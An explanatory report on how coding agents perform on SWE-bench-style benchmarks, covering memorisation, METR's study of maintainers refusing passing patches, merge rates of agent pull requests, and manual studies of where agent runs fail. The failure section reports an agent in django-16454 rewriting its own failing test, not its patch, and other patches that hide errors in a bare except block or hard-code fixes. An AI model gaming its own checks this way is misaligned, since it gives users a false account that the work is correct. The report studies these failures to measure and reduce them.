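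A better comparison would use two models with different training dates, in the same scaffold and with the same budget. Both would attempt an old batch of tasks and a newer one from the same projects, with patches of similar size. Model A's training ended before the newer batch appeared, while model B's ended after it. Both models could have memorised the old batch, but only B could have memorised the newer one. If the newer batch is harder, both scores should fall, and if memory also matters, A's should fall further:

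`effect of memory = A's drop − B's drop`

If A falls from 60% to 40% and B from 65% to 55%, greater difficulty would account for 10 points of A's drop and memory for the other 10. This assumes that harder tasks lower both scores equally. The FrontierCode results show that this is often false, so the two models need to be of similar ability. SWE-rebench and SWE-bench-Live are well suited to this test because each of their tasks has a date.

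## Whether maintainers would accept a passing patch

Hidden tests check only how a program behaves. Maintainers also have to read a patch and maintain the code for years, so they may reject one that passes every test. In March 2026, METR published a study by Whitfill, Wu, Becker and Rush that estimated how often maintainers would reject passing patches on SWE-bench Verified.

### How METR ran the study

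METR recruited two active maintainers from scikit-learn, one from pytest, and one from Sphinx, a program that builds documentation. These projects supply 95 of the 500 tasks in Verified. The patches came from Epoch AI's earlier runs of five models, ranging from an old version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The maintainers reviewed 296 AI patches. METR's counts for the five models add up to 265 patches that had passed the grader. The other 31 seem to be failing patches that METR included as a check.

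METR applied each patch to a private GitHub copy of the project as it was before the fix. The maintainers either accepted the patch or refused it by requesting changes, and gave their main reason for each refusal. METR did not tell them whether a person or an AI had written the patch. It made two allowances for the agents by removing leftover debugging files and asking the maintainers not to insist on new tests. In the main results, METR counted every patch that failed the grader as refused.

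The maintainers also reviewed 47 gold patches, which their projects had merged years earlier. They accepted only 68% of them. Most of the rest were close, since the maintainers rated about 85% of the gold patches as at least 80% of the way to being mergeable. METR concludes that final decisions are partly subjective, and it adjusts for this by dividing each acceptance rate by the human one:

`adjusted acceptance = share accepted ÷ 0.68`

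If maintainers accept 34% of a model's patches, its adjusted score is 50%, because the same maintainers accepted 68% of the human-written gold patches. The grader's scores need no adjustment, because every gold patch passes the tests.

### How many passing patches the maintainers refused

Across the five models, the acceptance rate averaged 34.9 percentage points below the grader's score before adjustment and 24.2 points below it after. The adjustment divides the acceptance rate by 0.68, so if `m` is the average rate before adjustment, `m ÷ 0.68 − m = 34.9 − 24.2`, and `m` is about 22.7%.

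| Average of the five models | Share of all tasks | Share of passing patches |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the grader | 57.6% | 100% |
| Accepted by maintainers | 22.7% | 39% |
| Accepted, adjusted | 33.4% | 58% |

By this calculation, the maintainers refused about 61% of the passing patches, or 42% after the adjustment. METR summarizes the adjusted share as "roughly half", which is a little high for the average but closer for the weaker models.

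The 68% acceptance rate for human patches is based on only 47 patches, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 54% to 80%, which would put the adjusted gap between 16 and 29 points. METR's margins of error don't include this uncertainty. The gap was 18.3 points for scikit-learn, 23.3 for Sphinx and 43.1 for pytest. A single maintainer reviewed all the pytest patches, so the larger gap there could reflect that person's standards as much as the project's.

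METR found weaker evidence that acceptance is improving more slowly than the grader's scores, by 9.6 points a year (standard error 5.5). When METR left out GPT-5, which was not the best model on the benchmark at its release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points (standard error 12.1). In scikit-learn, acceptance rose faster than the grader's scores. These results do not establish the slower trend, and METR does not treat it as established.

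METR also estimated each model's time horizon, which is the time a person would need for tasks that the model completes 50% of the time.

| Model | Passing patches reviewed | Time horizon, grader | Time horizon, maintainers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (old) | 30 | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
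| GPT-5 | 61 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

These times are rough estimates because most tasks in Verified are of similar length. Still, a forecaster who used the grader's figure for Sonnet 4.5 instead of the one based on maintainers' decisions would credit it with tasks about six times as long.

### Why they refused them

METR sorted the rejected patches by the main reason for rejection. Some did not fix the issue or had bugs of their own. Others fixed it but broke code elsewhere in the project. Those with the mildest problems worked but had poor code quality, for example because they were too long or ignored the project's conventions.

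The reasons for rejection changed from model to model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the grader far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers also found more passing patches that failed to fix the issue. Claude Opus 4 gained little in acceptance. Its progress was mostly on tasks where the older model had failed the tests and Opus 4 wrote a patch whose only problem was code quality. Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly in code quality. GPT-5 passed almost as many tasks as Sonnet 4.5, but its code quality was much worse than that of the Anthropic models.

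Other researchers have estimated that 11% to 20% of passing patches on Verified are wrong. If the same was true of METR's sample, wrong patches would account for at most about a third of the refusals. In most of the other cases, the code probably worked but the maintainers did not want it in that form.

### How much the study's limits matter

The most important limit of this comparison is that the agents had one attempt and no feedback. A human contributor whose patch is too long can shorten it after a reviewer comments, and the gold patches in the baseline were the final versions that projects had merged. METR therefore does not claim that the models could not write acceptable patches, and it expects better instructions to fix many of the quality problems. The limit matters because quality problems are usually easier to correct than a misunderstood bug.

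Acceptance may also have been lower because the maintainers reviewed the patches without the automated checks that normally run on a pull request. METR told them the patches had passed tests, but no tool flagged style errors, which an agent could have corrected before the review.

Because the issues are old, a project's standards may have changed since the original fix. This would affect human and AI patches alike, so the adjustment should largely correct for it. The maintainers may also have recognised some gold patches, since these are part of their own projects, which would have raised the human baseline and made the agents look worse.

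METR tested no model later than Sonnet 4.5. Claude Opus 5 has since solved 97% of Verified in Vals AI's tests, and maintainers' acceptance rates may have risen too. FrontierCode, by Lu and colleagues, is the closest to a repeat of METR's study with newer models, but its rubric scores cannot be compared with METR's acceptance rates.

### Were the failing patches really wrong?

For its main results, METR assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that fails the tests. To check this, METR had maintainers review 31 failing patches for 27 issues, and they found a valid patch for only one issue (3.7%). This seems to contradict OpenAI's audit, which found many tests that reject correct solutions.

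OpenAI and METR used different samples. OpenAI audited only tasks that o3 had not solved consistently, where faulty tests are probably more common. METR took its 27 issues from three projects and did not choose them at random.

OpenAI's engineers judged whether the tests could reject a correct solution, whereas METR's maintainers judged individual patches, which may be wrong even if the tests are unfair. Maintainers also refuse many patches that work.

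A rough calculation shows that both findings can be true. OpenAI's faulty tasks make up about 16% of Verified, and about 42% of the patches in METR's study failed the grader. If the agents failed all the faulty tasks, those tasks would account for 16 ÷ 42, or 38%, of the failures, or about 10 of the 27 issues. If half of the patches for those issues were sound, and maintainers accepted 39% of the sound ones, as they did with passing patches, they would have accepted about two. METR found that they accepted one.

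METR checked so few issues that the true rate of wrongly rejected patches could be as high as 19%. Even a 19% rate would add only about 8 points to unadjusted acceptance, leaving most of the 34.9-point gap. The check therefore supports METR's main result, but it is poor evidence that the tests in Verified are fair.

### Pull requests in real repositories

Coding agents also open pull requests in public projects, where maintainers decide whether to merge them. The largest research collection, *AIDev* (2026), contains 932,791 of these pull requests from 116,211 repositories. Its first analysis, *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (2025), covered 7,122 agent pull requests in projects with at least 500 GitHub stars. These projects accepted 76.8% of a sample of human pull requests, compared with 65.3% for OpenAI's Codex, 48.9% for Devin and 38.2% for GitHub Copilot.

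Two later studies used the same collection. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (Pinna, Gong and colleagues, 2026) kept only 7,156 closed pull requests that someone other than the author had commented on. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) added data up to November 2025 for popular Python projects and adjusted for differences between repositories.

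| Author | 2025 analysis, all | 2025 analysis, decided only | Pinna and colleagues | Mazloomzadeh and colleagues, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 76.8% | 82.7% | not given | about 85% (not adjusted) |
| Codex | 65.3% | 75.4% | 77.9% | 73.5% |
| Claude Code | 52.5% | 61.6% | 71.9% | 84.3% |
| Cursor | 51.4% | 70.5% | 74.5% | 63.9% |
| Copilot | 38.2% | 54.3% | 68.0% | 59.6% |
| Devin | 48.9% | 50.3% | 61.6% | 43.0% |

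The "decided only" column leaves out pull requests that the projects had neither accepted nor rejected, which were probably still open. They made up 30% of Copilot's total, and without them Copilot overtakes Devin. The adjustment for repositories also matters. Codex's unadjusted merge rate in the Python projects was 90%, which suggests that many of its pull requests went to projects that merge nearly everything. The results for Claude Code are the least certain because they come from at most 219 pull requests in each study.

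Devin has the lowest rate in three of the four columns and the second lowest in the other. Cognition reports a rate of 67% among its own customers, who choose which jobs to give Devin, and this is higher than any of these.

### Differences in tasks and in who decides

Agents' acceptance rates depend partly on the kind of work they do. Pinna and colleagues found that projects accepted 82.1% of documentation changes but only 66.1% of new features, 66.0% of bug fixes and 55.4% of performance improvements. In the 2025 analysis, documentation made up 21.3% of Codex's pull requests and 7.8% of those written by humans. If Codex had written as little documentation as the humans did, its acceptance rate would have been about 61% instead of 65.3%.

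For bug fixes, the closest match to SWE-bench tasks, the acceptance rate was 83.0% for Codex, 80.4% for Cursor and 45.6% for Devin, so the mix of tasks cannot explain Devin's low overall rate. But the agents may have worked on bugs of different difficulty, and in projects with different standards for accepting patches.

The person who merges an agent's work is often the one who asked for it. Russo (2026), in *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters*, found that project owners or members launched at least 43.8% of the agent pull requests and wrote 27.8% of the human ones. Of the merged agent pull requests, 57.7% were merged within six minutes. A merge that quick may mean that the developer had already checked the code elsewhere, or that nobody checked it.

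Small personal projects make this problem worse. *Investigating Autonomous Agent Contributions in the Wild* (Popescu, Gros and colleagues, 2026) found higher merge rates for Claude Code and Codex than for humans in a sample of about 112,000 pull requests from mid-2025. But about 75% of the Codex pull requests were in repositories with no stars, compared with 40.5% of the human ones.

Human merge rates have the same weakness. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) compared pull requests in five repositories and found that 41% of agents' and 80% of humans' were merged. Counting only merges by someone other than the author, the rates were 39% and 35%, so nearly the whole gap came from people merging their own work. Among pull requests that a reviewer had approved, 95% of agents' and 96% of humans' were merged.

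A fairer comparison uses the same developers and projects. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) reports that Watanabe and colleagues made this comparison for Claude Code and found that its pull requests still had a lower merge rate than the developers' own. Differences between developers or projects cannot explain this result, but the developers may have given the agent different work.

All these rates measure an agent and a person together. The person chooses the task, can discard a bad patch before anyone else sees it, and can ask for changes. Popescu and colleagues cite a finding that projects merged nearly 55% of Claude Code's pull requests without revision, so many of the others may have needed further work. METR's agents had no such help, which may be why its acceptance rates are lower than most rates from real projects.

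### Does a merge mean the code is good?

Maintainers also merge patches that do not work. *Merged, Not Measured* tested 30 merged performance fixes by agents, and only 18 delivered the improvement. In 17 of 28 fixes that came with tests, the tests also passed on the old code, so they could not show that the fix worked. *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (2026) reports that projects merged 73.5% of the agents' refactoring work, although many of the merged changes triggered new warnings from a code checker.

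Evidence on what happens after a merge is more favourable. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) found that projects later reverted 6.1% of Codex's pull requests, about half the rate for human pull requests. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues found that merged agent code caused bugs about as often as human code, or less often.

Maintainers may likewise reject a patch for reasons that have little to do with its code. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* cites a study of rejected agent pull requests in which the main causes included reviewers abandoning the request and duplicated work, as well as failed builds and tests.

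### Maintainers' standards are changing

Most of these figures date from 2025, and the number of agent pull requests has grown greatly since then. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026) cites GitHub's figure of more than 17 million a month in June 2026. In *My plan for reviewing PRs in Open Source Projects*, Lamb (2026) describes being overwhelmed by large AI-written changes to the data software he helps maintain. He now plans to concentrate on contributors who use the software.

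Another maintainer, de Icaza (2026), writes in *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions* that AI fixes to his terminal software went from plainly wrong to roughly right within a year. This fits the improvement in benchmark scores, but it is one person's experience with one project.

*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Roy, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners and found that AI authorship alone was not a reason to reject a pull request. Reviewers wanted a limited change, evidence that it works, and a person who would answer questions and take responsibility for the code after the merge. In practice, some maintainers do object to AI authorship itself. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Vanderose, 2026) examined contributions that maintainers had labelled as low-quality AI work. Most maintainers gave no reason for the label, and the reasons others gave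 ranged from failed builds to "looks AI to me".

Some projects, including the Ladybird web browser and OpenAI's Codex agent, no longer accept outside code. Projects that turn off pull requests entirely drop out of new research samples, so future acceptance rates will come only from projects that still allow pull requests.

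## Where agents go wrong in a run

Tests and maintainers evaluate only the finished patch, so researchers read a run's trajectory to find out how it went wrong. A failed run often contains several mistakes, such as a misread issue followed by a poor test, so the results depend partly on which mistakes the researchers count.

### Two manual studies of failed runs

Jiang and colleagues manually examined failures on SWE-bench Verified, as did Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) in *An Empirical Study on Failures in Automated Issue Solving*.

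| | Liu and colleagues, September 2025 | Jiang and colleagues, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 |
| Scaffolds | OpenHands, Tools + Claude (Anthropic's own), Agentless | mini-SWE-agent |
| Tasks | 150, drawn from the 329 that at least one scaffold failed | 100, drawn from all 500 |
| Attempts per task | One in each scaffold | Three by each model, 900 in total |
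| Failures examined | 342 | 243 |
| Labels per failure | One or more | One |
| Annotators | Four, with two reading each case | Three |

Liu and colleagues used logs from the public leaderboard. Two doctoral students first read 50 OpenHands trajectories and drew up a list of failure types. Four annotators then recorded which types occurred in each case, the step where the run went wrong, and the cause. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.72 to 0.77, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect.

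All three scaffolds used the same model, so the study isolates the effect of the scaffold fairly well. Agentless failed mostly at localization, making an error there in 51.3% of its failed tasks. The two agents, which can go back and look elsewhere, had trouble later. Faulty testing or iteration, such as misreading a test result or repeating the same edit, occurred in 49.1% of OpenHands' failed tasks and 51.7% of Tools + Claude's. For OpenHands, this stage accounted for 27% of failures on tasks estimated to take under 15 minutes and 64% on tasks of an hour or more, although the sample had only 20 of these longer tasks.

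Jiang and colleagues ran the agents themselves. They compared each failed patch with the gold patch, traced back through the log to the earliest decisive mistake, and labelled the run by that mistake.

| Where the run went wrong | Failures | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy and logic: an incomplete, harmful or hard-coded fix | 90 | 37.0% |
| Problem understanding: a missed technical rule or a misleading hint | 71 | 29.2% |
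| Grader refused a patch that looked correct | 40 | 16.5% |
| Patch broke other code or ran its logic at the wrong moment | 21 | 8.6% |
| Localization | 17 | 7.0% |
| Tool use | 4 | 1.6% |

One of the refused patches was for django-14771. When Django restarts itself, it should pass on any `-X` options the user gave to Python. Gemini 3 Pro passed the option as two items, `-X` and `utf8`, while the gold patch joins them as `-Xutf8`. Python accepts both forms, but the hidden test compares the list item by item.

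The studies suggest that agents have become good at finding the faulty code and now fail mainly when they decide what to change. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) provides further evidence from 9,374 trajectories by 19 agents. All 19 agents failed on the same 12 tasks whose gold patches change at most ten lines in one file. Yet the best agent on each task found the right file in all 12 cases and edited it in 10.

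The two sets of percentages are not strictly comparable. If an agent misread the issue and then got stuck in a loop, Liu and colleagues would record both failures, while Jiang and colleagues would record only the misreading. "Validation" means the agent's own testing in the 2025 study but mostly covers disagreements with the grader in the 2026 study. The models, scaffolds and tasks also differed, and a single hard task could account for nine of the 243 failures.

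The scaffold alone can greatly change the mix of failures. In *Pairing Matters*, Zhao, Poskitt and Lo (2026) ran three small open models in six scaffolds on 100 Verified tasks. Of the 1,100 failed runs, 35.1% ended in a loop or at a limit, 32.9% produced a wrong or incomplete fix, and 11.7% changed none of the files in the gold patch. With Qwen3-Coder-Next, loops and limits accounted for 95% of the failures in SWE-agent but 32% in OpenHands. Two Claude models labelled the runs but agreed on only 71% of them (kappa 0.60), and Claude Sonnet 5 settled the rest. Zhao and colleagues also adjusted some limits to stop very long runs, which may have increased the share that ended at a limit.

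Localization may also look easy on SWE-bench because the issue tells the agent what is wrong. In *SWEeper-Bench* (2026), agents must find bugs in interactive software by using it. Across 14 agents, 75.4% of runs reached the faulty feature, but only 43.8% identified the cause, according to a model that judged the trajectories. The final patch passed the test for the bug in 41.0% of runs. Agents that found the cause therefore usually fixed the bug, and most failures came earlier.

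### Following a wrong lead

The person who reports an issue can suggest the wrong fix. Jiang and colleagues blamed misleading hints in issues or code comments for 27 failures, nine for each model. Their main example is scikit-learn-26194, which concerns the ROC curve, a graph of a classifier's true and false alarms at different thresholds. The curve must begin at a threshold above every score, where the classifier raises no alarms. Scikit-learn set this threshold by adding 1 to the highest score, which could give an impossible value such as 1.9 when the scores were probabilities. The reporter suggested capping the threshold at 1, and Gemini 3 Pro did so. The gold patch sets it to infinity.

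Jiang and colleagues argue that the cap can make the curve start in the wrong place, but the code they print avoids this by adding 1 as before when the capped value is not above the highest score. When the highest score is exactly 1, the threshold is therefore still 2, so the reporter's problem remains and Gemini's patch is incomplete. But the reporter objected to a threshold above 1, and infinity is also above 1, so an agent could hardly tell from the complaint that the developers would choose infinity. If the hidden tests require infinity, this failure is partly due to the benchmark.

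Liu and colleagues describe a clearer case, scikit-learn-25102, in which the library lost information about the types of data in a table. The reporter proposed a detailed change to the code that formats the output, and the tool edited that code. But scikit-learn had already lost the information earlier, when it converted the input to a plain array.

Error messages can mislead in the same way. When a Python program crashes, it prints a list of the function calls that led to the crash and the line where it stopped. In sympy-12420, that line was in the file `radsimp.py`:

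```
g = a[0]
IndexError: tuple index out of range
```

The code tries to read the first item of a tuple (a list-like object), but the tuple is empty. The tool edited `radsimp.py` to handle the error. The mistake was in `sqrtdenest.py`, which should not have passed on an empty tuple. The correct fix is a check in that file, before the call.

Mehtiyev and Assunção found that agents failed 10 of the 12 small unsolved tasks because they misjudged where in the program to intervene. In many of these, the agent treated a symptom instead of the cause. In matplotlib-23476, the library doubles a figure's resolution on certain screens. It saved the doubled value with the figure, so the resolution doubled again each time a user saved and reloaded it, from 200 to 400 to 800. The three-line gold patch restores the original value before saving. The best agent instead tried to prevent the doubling by editing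 four files of display code.

When all 19 agents fail a task, its tests may also be unfair. Claude Opus 5 later solved at least 40 of the 55 Verified tasks that no agent in the study solved, since it failed only 15 Verified tasks in total in Vals AI's evaluation.

### Fixes that hide the problem or cover too little

Some patches remove the error message and leave the problem. Django can convert database records to formats such as JSON. To save time, it loads only the ID numbers of related records, using an instruction called `only("pk")`. In django-16938, this conflicted with projects that had set Django to load further related data, and the conversion failed. The tool put the instruction inside a block that ignores errors:

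```
try:
    qs = qs.only("pk")
except:
    pass
```

The correct fix changes the query so that the two settings no longer conflict. The tool's patch may not even have hidden the error, because Django normally runs a query only when the program reads the results, which happens after this block.

Other patches work only for the case described in the bug report. Django's password-reset links contain a token calculated from the user's data, so a link stops working when that data changes. In django-13551, the reporter asked for a change of email address to cancel old links too. The tool added the user's `email` field to the calculation, which works for an ordinary Django site. But a project can give that field another name, and then the patch adds an empty string and the old link still works. The developers' fix looks up the field's name with `get_email_field_name()`.

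In the study by Jiang and colleagues, incomplete fixes of various kinds were the largest group of strategy and logic failures. In astropy-14182, a user wanted to write tables with extra header rows. Claude 4.5 Sonnet made this work but left the code for reading tables unchanged. When astropy read such a table back, it treated the extra header rows as data and crashed. The issue was about writing tables, so the agent had to infer that astropy should also be able to read them back.

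### Faulty tests, failed commands and loops

An agent's own test helps only if the agent treats a failure as evidence against the patch. In django-16454, the first patch failed the agent's test. The agent then rewrote the test instead of the patch, arguing that the new version would "better match real Django usage". The patch passed the new test but still did not meet the original requirements.

An agent can also go wrong by assuming that a command worked. In scikit-learn-13135, GPT-5 found the cause of the bug and chose the right fix, sorting a list of cluster centres. It tried to insert the line with `sed`, a text-replacement program, but its search pattern did not match anything in the file, so `sed` changed nothing and still returned the code for success. When the tests kept failing, GPT-5 concluded that its idea was wrong and replaced it with a worse one. Tool failures of this kind were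 rare in the newer study.

Agents waste the most time in loops, where they may keep making nearly identical edits or switch between unrelated ideas without learning from the failures. Liu and colleagues found that 80% of OpenHands' successful runs finished within 25 rounds of command and response, and 80% of its failed runs within 54. For Tools + Claude, 80% of successful runs finished within 19 rounds.

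Stopping every run at 25 rounds would lose a fifth of OpenHands' successes, lowering its score from 53% to about 42%. Run length is also a poor sign of failure when comparing agents. Mehtiyev and Assunção confirmed that each agent's failed runs were longer than its successful ones, by 14% to 112%. But when they compared different agents on the same task, successful runs were longer, averaging 44.0 steps against 39.6 for failed runs. Hard tasks take longer and fail more often, but on a given task a weak agent may submit a bad patch early.

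How an agent uses its steps is more informative than how many it takes. In one SWE-agent run on django-15863, Claude 4 Sonnet took 37 actions, reproduced the bug, made one edit and tested it several times. In another, GPT-4 took 36 actions, produced 28 syntax errors and never ran the project's tests. Across the 19 agents, those that read more code before their first edit and spent more of the run on testing tended to solve more tasks. This does not prove that these habits cause success, because the agents that had them often used stronger models too. One agent, Trae with Doubao, solved 78.5% of the tasks with almost no testing.

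In all 900 runs in the study by Jiang and colleagues, the newer models submitted their work well short of the caps of 250 steps and $5, instead of looping until a limit stopped them. They still processed far more text when they failed. GPT-5, for example, wrote about 15,800 tokens in a failed run and 8,200 in a successful one.

An agent may make its decisive mistake long before it is obviously stuck in a loop. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) had human annotators identify when mistakes occurred in 1,184 failed runs on Terminal-Bench, which covers a wider range of tasks than fixing issues. In half of the runs, the agent had made its decisive mistake by step 7 and was beyond recovery by about step 12, meaning that it never corrected its course afterwards. The first visible sign of trouble came at around step 16.

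### Failures on SWE-bench Pro

Deng and colleagues used GPT-5 to label failed runs on the public part of SWE-bench Pro. They gave it the last 20 turns of each run and descriptions of the possible failure types, and it chose one type per run. All the runs had the $2 cap and the 50-turn limit. The shares below are calculated from the published counts. "Other" includes ignored instructions and missed edge cases.

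| Model | Failures counted | Wrong solution | Syntax error | Wrong file | Tool misuse | Context full | Loop | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 689 | 37% | 23% | 4% | 18% | 7% | 1% | 10% |
| GPT-5, high effort | 541 | 11% | 8% | 2% | 70% | 2% | 1% | 6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 533 | 11% | 3% | 1% | 5% | 32% | 19% | 29% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | 712 | 19% | 30% | 2% | 39% | 7% | 1% | 2% |
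| GPT-4o | 789 | 33% | 26% | 8% | 28% | 0% | 0% | 5% |
| Qwen3 32B | 643 | 12% | 23% | 9% | 42% | 1% | 10% | 3% |

Choosing the wrong file was a minor cause of failure for every model, which agrees with the newer of the two manual studies. The models' other failures differed widely. Opus 4.1 usually submitted a patch that was wrong or contained a syntax error. Sonnet 4 often filled its context window, the amount of text a model can process at once, or kept rereading files. GPT-5 submitted no patch in 73% of its failed runs, and the judge attributed nearly all of these to tool misuse.

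That last result is doubtful. Jiang and colleagues attributed only four failures to tool use across all three of their models, including GPT-5. The spending cap probably explains much of the difference. Without it, GPT-5 solved about 116 more tasks, so many of the failures in the table may have been runs that ran out of money. The judge had no separate category for these runs, though running out of money was one of several things that could count as "other".

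The counts also conflict with the published scores. The table lists 789 failures for GPT-4o, but the benchmark has only 731 public tasks. Opus 4.1 solved 22.7% of the tasks, so it failed about 565, but the table lists 689. Of the five models other than GPT-4o, only GPT-5's count matches its score. Some percentages in the paper's text also differ from the table, but only by a few points.

Even if the counts are correct, a judge that reads only the last 20 turns may miss the original mistake. In a 50-turn run, it reads nothing before turn 31. Deng and colleagues chose 20 turns because the judge's labels matched human labels better than with 10 or 40. As evidence that the method is reliable in general, they cite Yang and colleagues, who found 87% agreement between model and human for SWE-agent. That result came from another benchmark and does not show how well GPT-5 judges these runs, including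 its own. The judge also had no label for unfair tests, and later audits found many of these in SWE-bench Pro, so some of the solutions labeled wrong may have been right.

### Remedies that researchers have tested

The simplest remedy is to give the agent more information, which Jiang and colleagues tried on tasks that models had failed in every attempt. In django-13023, the issue mentions only `TypeError`, but the hidden tests also require the code to handle `ValueError`. When the researchers added a warning that the issue might be incomplete and that hidden tests often cover more than it describes, all three models handled both errors and passed. Extra instructions did not help when a model lacked specialised knowledge, so the researchers recommend letting agents look up documentation in those cases. They intended these trials to diagnose failures, since a user would rarely know which requirement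 is missing.

Liu and colleagues added a second agent to OpenHands to supervise the first. The working agent must consult the supervisor at certain points, such as before it writes a fix. The supervisor also reviews the record every 25 rounds and steps in if the work has stalled. The supervisor's instructions include the researchers' list of failure types. Both agents used Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

In django-11239, the working agent had to pass security settings to `psql`, PostgreSQL's command-line program, and planned to send them as command-line arguments. The supervisor explained that `psql` takes them from environment variables such as `PGSSLMODE`, and the revised patch passed. Overall, the pair solved 24 of the 108 sampled tasks that OpenHands had failed, or 22.2%.

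Some of the 24 might have succeeded on a second attempt without a supervisor, because repeated runs often give different results. Liu and colleagues did not test this. They also wrote the supervisor's list of failure types after studying these same tasks, and they did not check whether supervision would make OpenHands fail on tasks it had already solved.

Their comparison with a stronger model is hard to believe. They report that OpenHands with Claude 4 Sonnet solved only 7 of the 108 tasks. On the leaderboard, that combination solved 352 tasks in Verified (70.4%), against 265 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It must therefore have solved at least 87 (37%) of the 235 tasks that the older model failed, which would be about 40 in a random sample of 108. The researchers may have run the newer model under tighter limits. Judging by the leaderboard, using a better model would have fixed more of the failures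 than adding the supervisor did.

Supervision during a run can also lower an agent's score. *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested an existing system called SWE-PRM, in which Claude Sonnet 4 watches a run and sends advice when it detects a known type of error. The advice raised the score of a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, from 48.2% to 52.4%, but lowered the score of the stronger Qwen3.6-27B from 66.6% to 63.4%.

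Wang and colleagues' own method stops runs that seem likely to fail and starts again. A very small model reads the issue and the last eight steps, then estimates whether the run will fail. If it predicts failure, the scaffold starts a new run without the old conversation, so the agent does not see the earlier reasoning, but it can inspect the old edits and apply or ignore them. With the threshold set to stop about a quarter of the runs that would have succeeded, this raised Qwen3.6-27B's score from 66.6% to 71.8%. Restarting without the old edits gave only 66.8%.

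The published rates can be converted into counts for the 500 test runs, which covered 100 tasks five times each:

| Of 500 runs | Restart with old edits available | Restart from nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Failing runs stopped | 114 | 114 |
| of which the restart succeeded | 33 | 23 |
| Successful runs stopped by mistake | 80 | 80 |
| of which the restart failed | 7 | 22 |
| Net gain in solved runs | 26 | 1 |

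Keeping the old edits rescued 10 more failing runs and saved 15 that the alarm had stopped by mistake, so most of the advantage came from not losing good work. The method used 43.8% more tokens than single runs without restarts. Wang and colleagues tested it only with mini-SWE-agent on Verified and trained the small model on other tasks from the same benchmark, so the method may work less well on unfamiliar projects.

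Intervening in a run helps less as agents improve, because there are fewer failures to rescue and more successes to disrupt. *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) reports that interventions do harm mostly where agents usually succeed. Intervention helped, or at least did not hurt, a model that failed 85.3% of the time without it. The paper puts the break-even failure rate for that case at 74%.

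The same arithmetic applies to restarts. Suppose an agent solves 485 of 500 tasks, as Claude Opus 5 did on Verified, and the alarm and restarts work at the rates Wang and colleagues measured. Restarts would turn about 3 of the 15 failures into successes and about 10 of the successes into failures, a net loss of about 7 tasks. A stricter alarm would interrupt fewer successful runs but also detect fewer failing ones.

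## Why fixes that span several files fail more often

Liu and colleagues found that three agent scaffolds from 2024, all using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved more than half of the SWE-bench Verified tasks whose gold patch changes one file. On tasks whose gold patch changes several files, OpenHands solved only 25.3%, Agentless 18.3% and Tools + Claude 11.3%.

Verified has 71 multi-file tasks, so 18, 13 and 8 successes would give these rates to within a tenth of a point. Subtracting those successes from each scaffold's total gives single-file rates of 55% to 58%, the same range that Liu and colleagues report, so the counts are almost certainly right.

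| Scaffold | Single-file tasks solved (of 429) | Multi-file tasks solved (of 71) | 95% range for the multi-file rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 247 (58%) | 18 (25%) | 17% to 37% |
| Agentless | 241 (56%) | 13 (18%) | 11% to 29% |
| Tools + Claude | 237 (55%) | 8 (11%) | 6% to 21% |

The gap between the two kinds of task is much larger than the margins of error, but the ranking of the scaffolds is less certain. Liu and colleagues describe OpenHands as the most resilient on complex tasks, but it leads Agentless by only five tasks.

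### Results for newer models

The best current models do far better. In Vals AI's tests, Claude Opus 5 failed 15 of the 500 Verified tasks. Even if all 15 were multi-file tasks, it would have solved 79% of those (56 of 71) and every single-file task. The gap between its two success rates is therefore at most 21 points, compared with 32 for OpenHands in 2024.

Results on the repaired version of SWE-bench Pro support the same conclusion. *SWE-Proof* (2026) reports that gold patches for the Python tasks in the original version change a median of three files, compared with one in Verified. Yet Opus 5 failed only four of the 642 repaired tasks that Dan and colleagues released. For this model, changing several files is no longer much of an obstacle when the instructions state what the tests require.

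Neither result is broken down by number of files. The newest such breakdown, in *SWE-GPU-Bench* (2026), is for an older model, GPT-5.1-Codex, and covers only software for graphics processors.

| GPT-5.1-Codex | 1–2 files | 5 or more files |
|---|---|---|
| Working as an agent | 37.5% | 21.4% |
| Writing all changes in a single pass | 24.6% | 4.8% |

When fixes spanned more files, the success rate fell by about two fifths for the agent and four fifths for models that wrote the fix in a single pass. The single-pass models often wrote code in one file that did not match a function or data type in another. A compiler reports such mismatches immediately, but only the agent could use its reports.

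*MobileDev-Bench* (2026), which covers mobile apps, also tested models without an agent loop. When a program chose the files for them, the models solved 12.7% to 15.5% of single-file tasks and almost none of those involving four or more files.

*Agent trajectories as programs* (2026) found that success falls as agents edit more files, steeply for older models and mildly for newer ones. This is weaker evidence because the paper counts the files the agent edited, and a struggling agent may edit more files than the task needs.

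### How agents miss part of a change

**The search stops too early.** Jiang and colleagues describe django-16560, which concerns constraints, the rules that a database enforces on its data. The task is to let programmers attach an error code to every type of constraint. The models found the parent class, `BaseConstraint`, and updated it along with the child classes in the same package. They missed `ExclusionConstraint`, which is in a separate package for PostgreSQL databases:

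```
Changed:  django/db/models/constraints.py
Missed:   django/contrib/postgres/constraints.py
```

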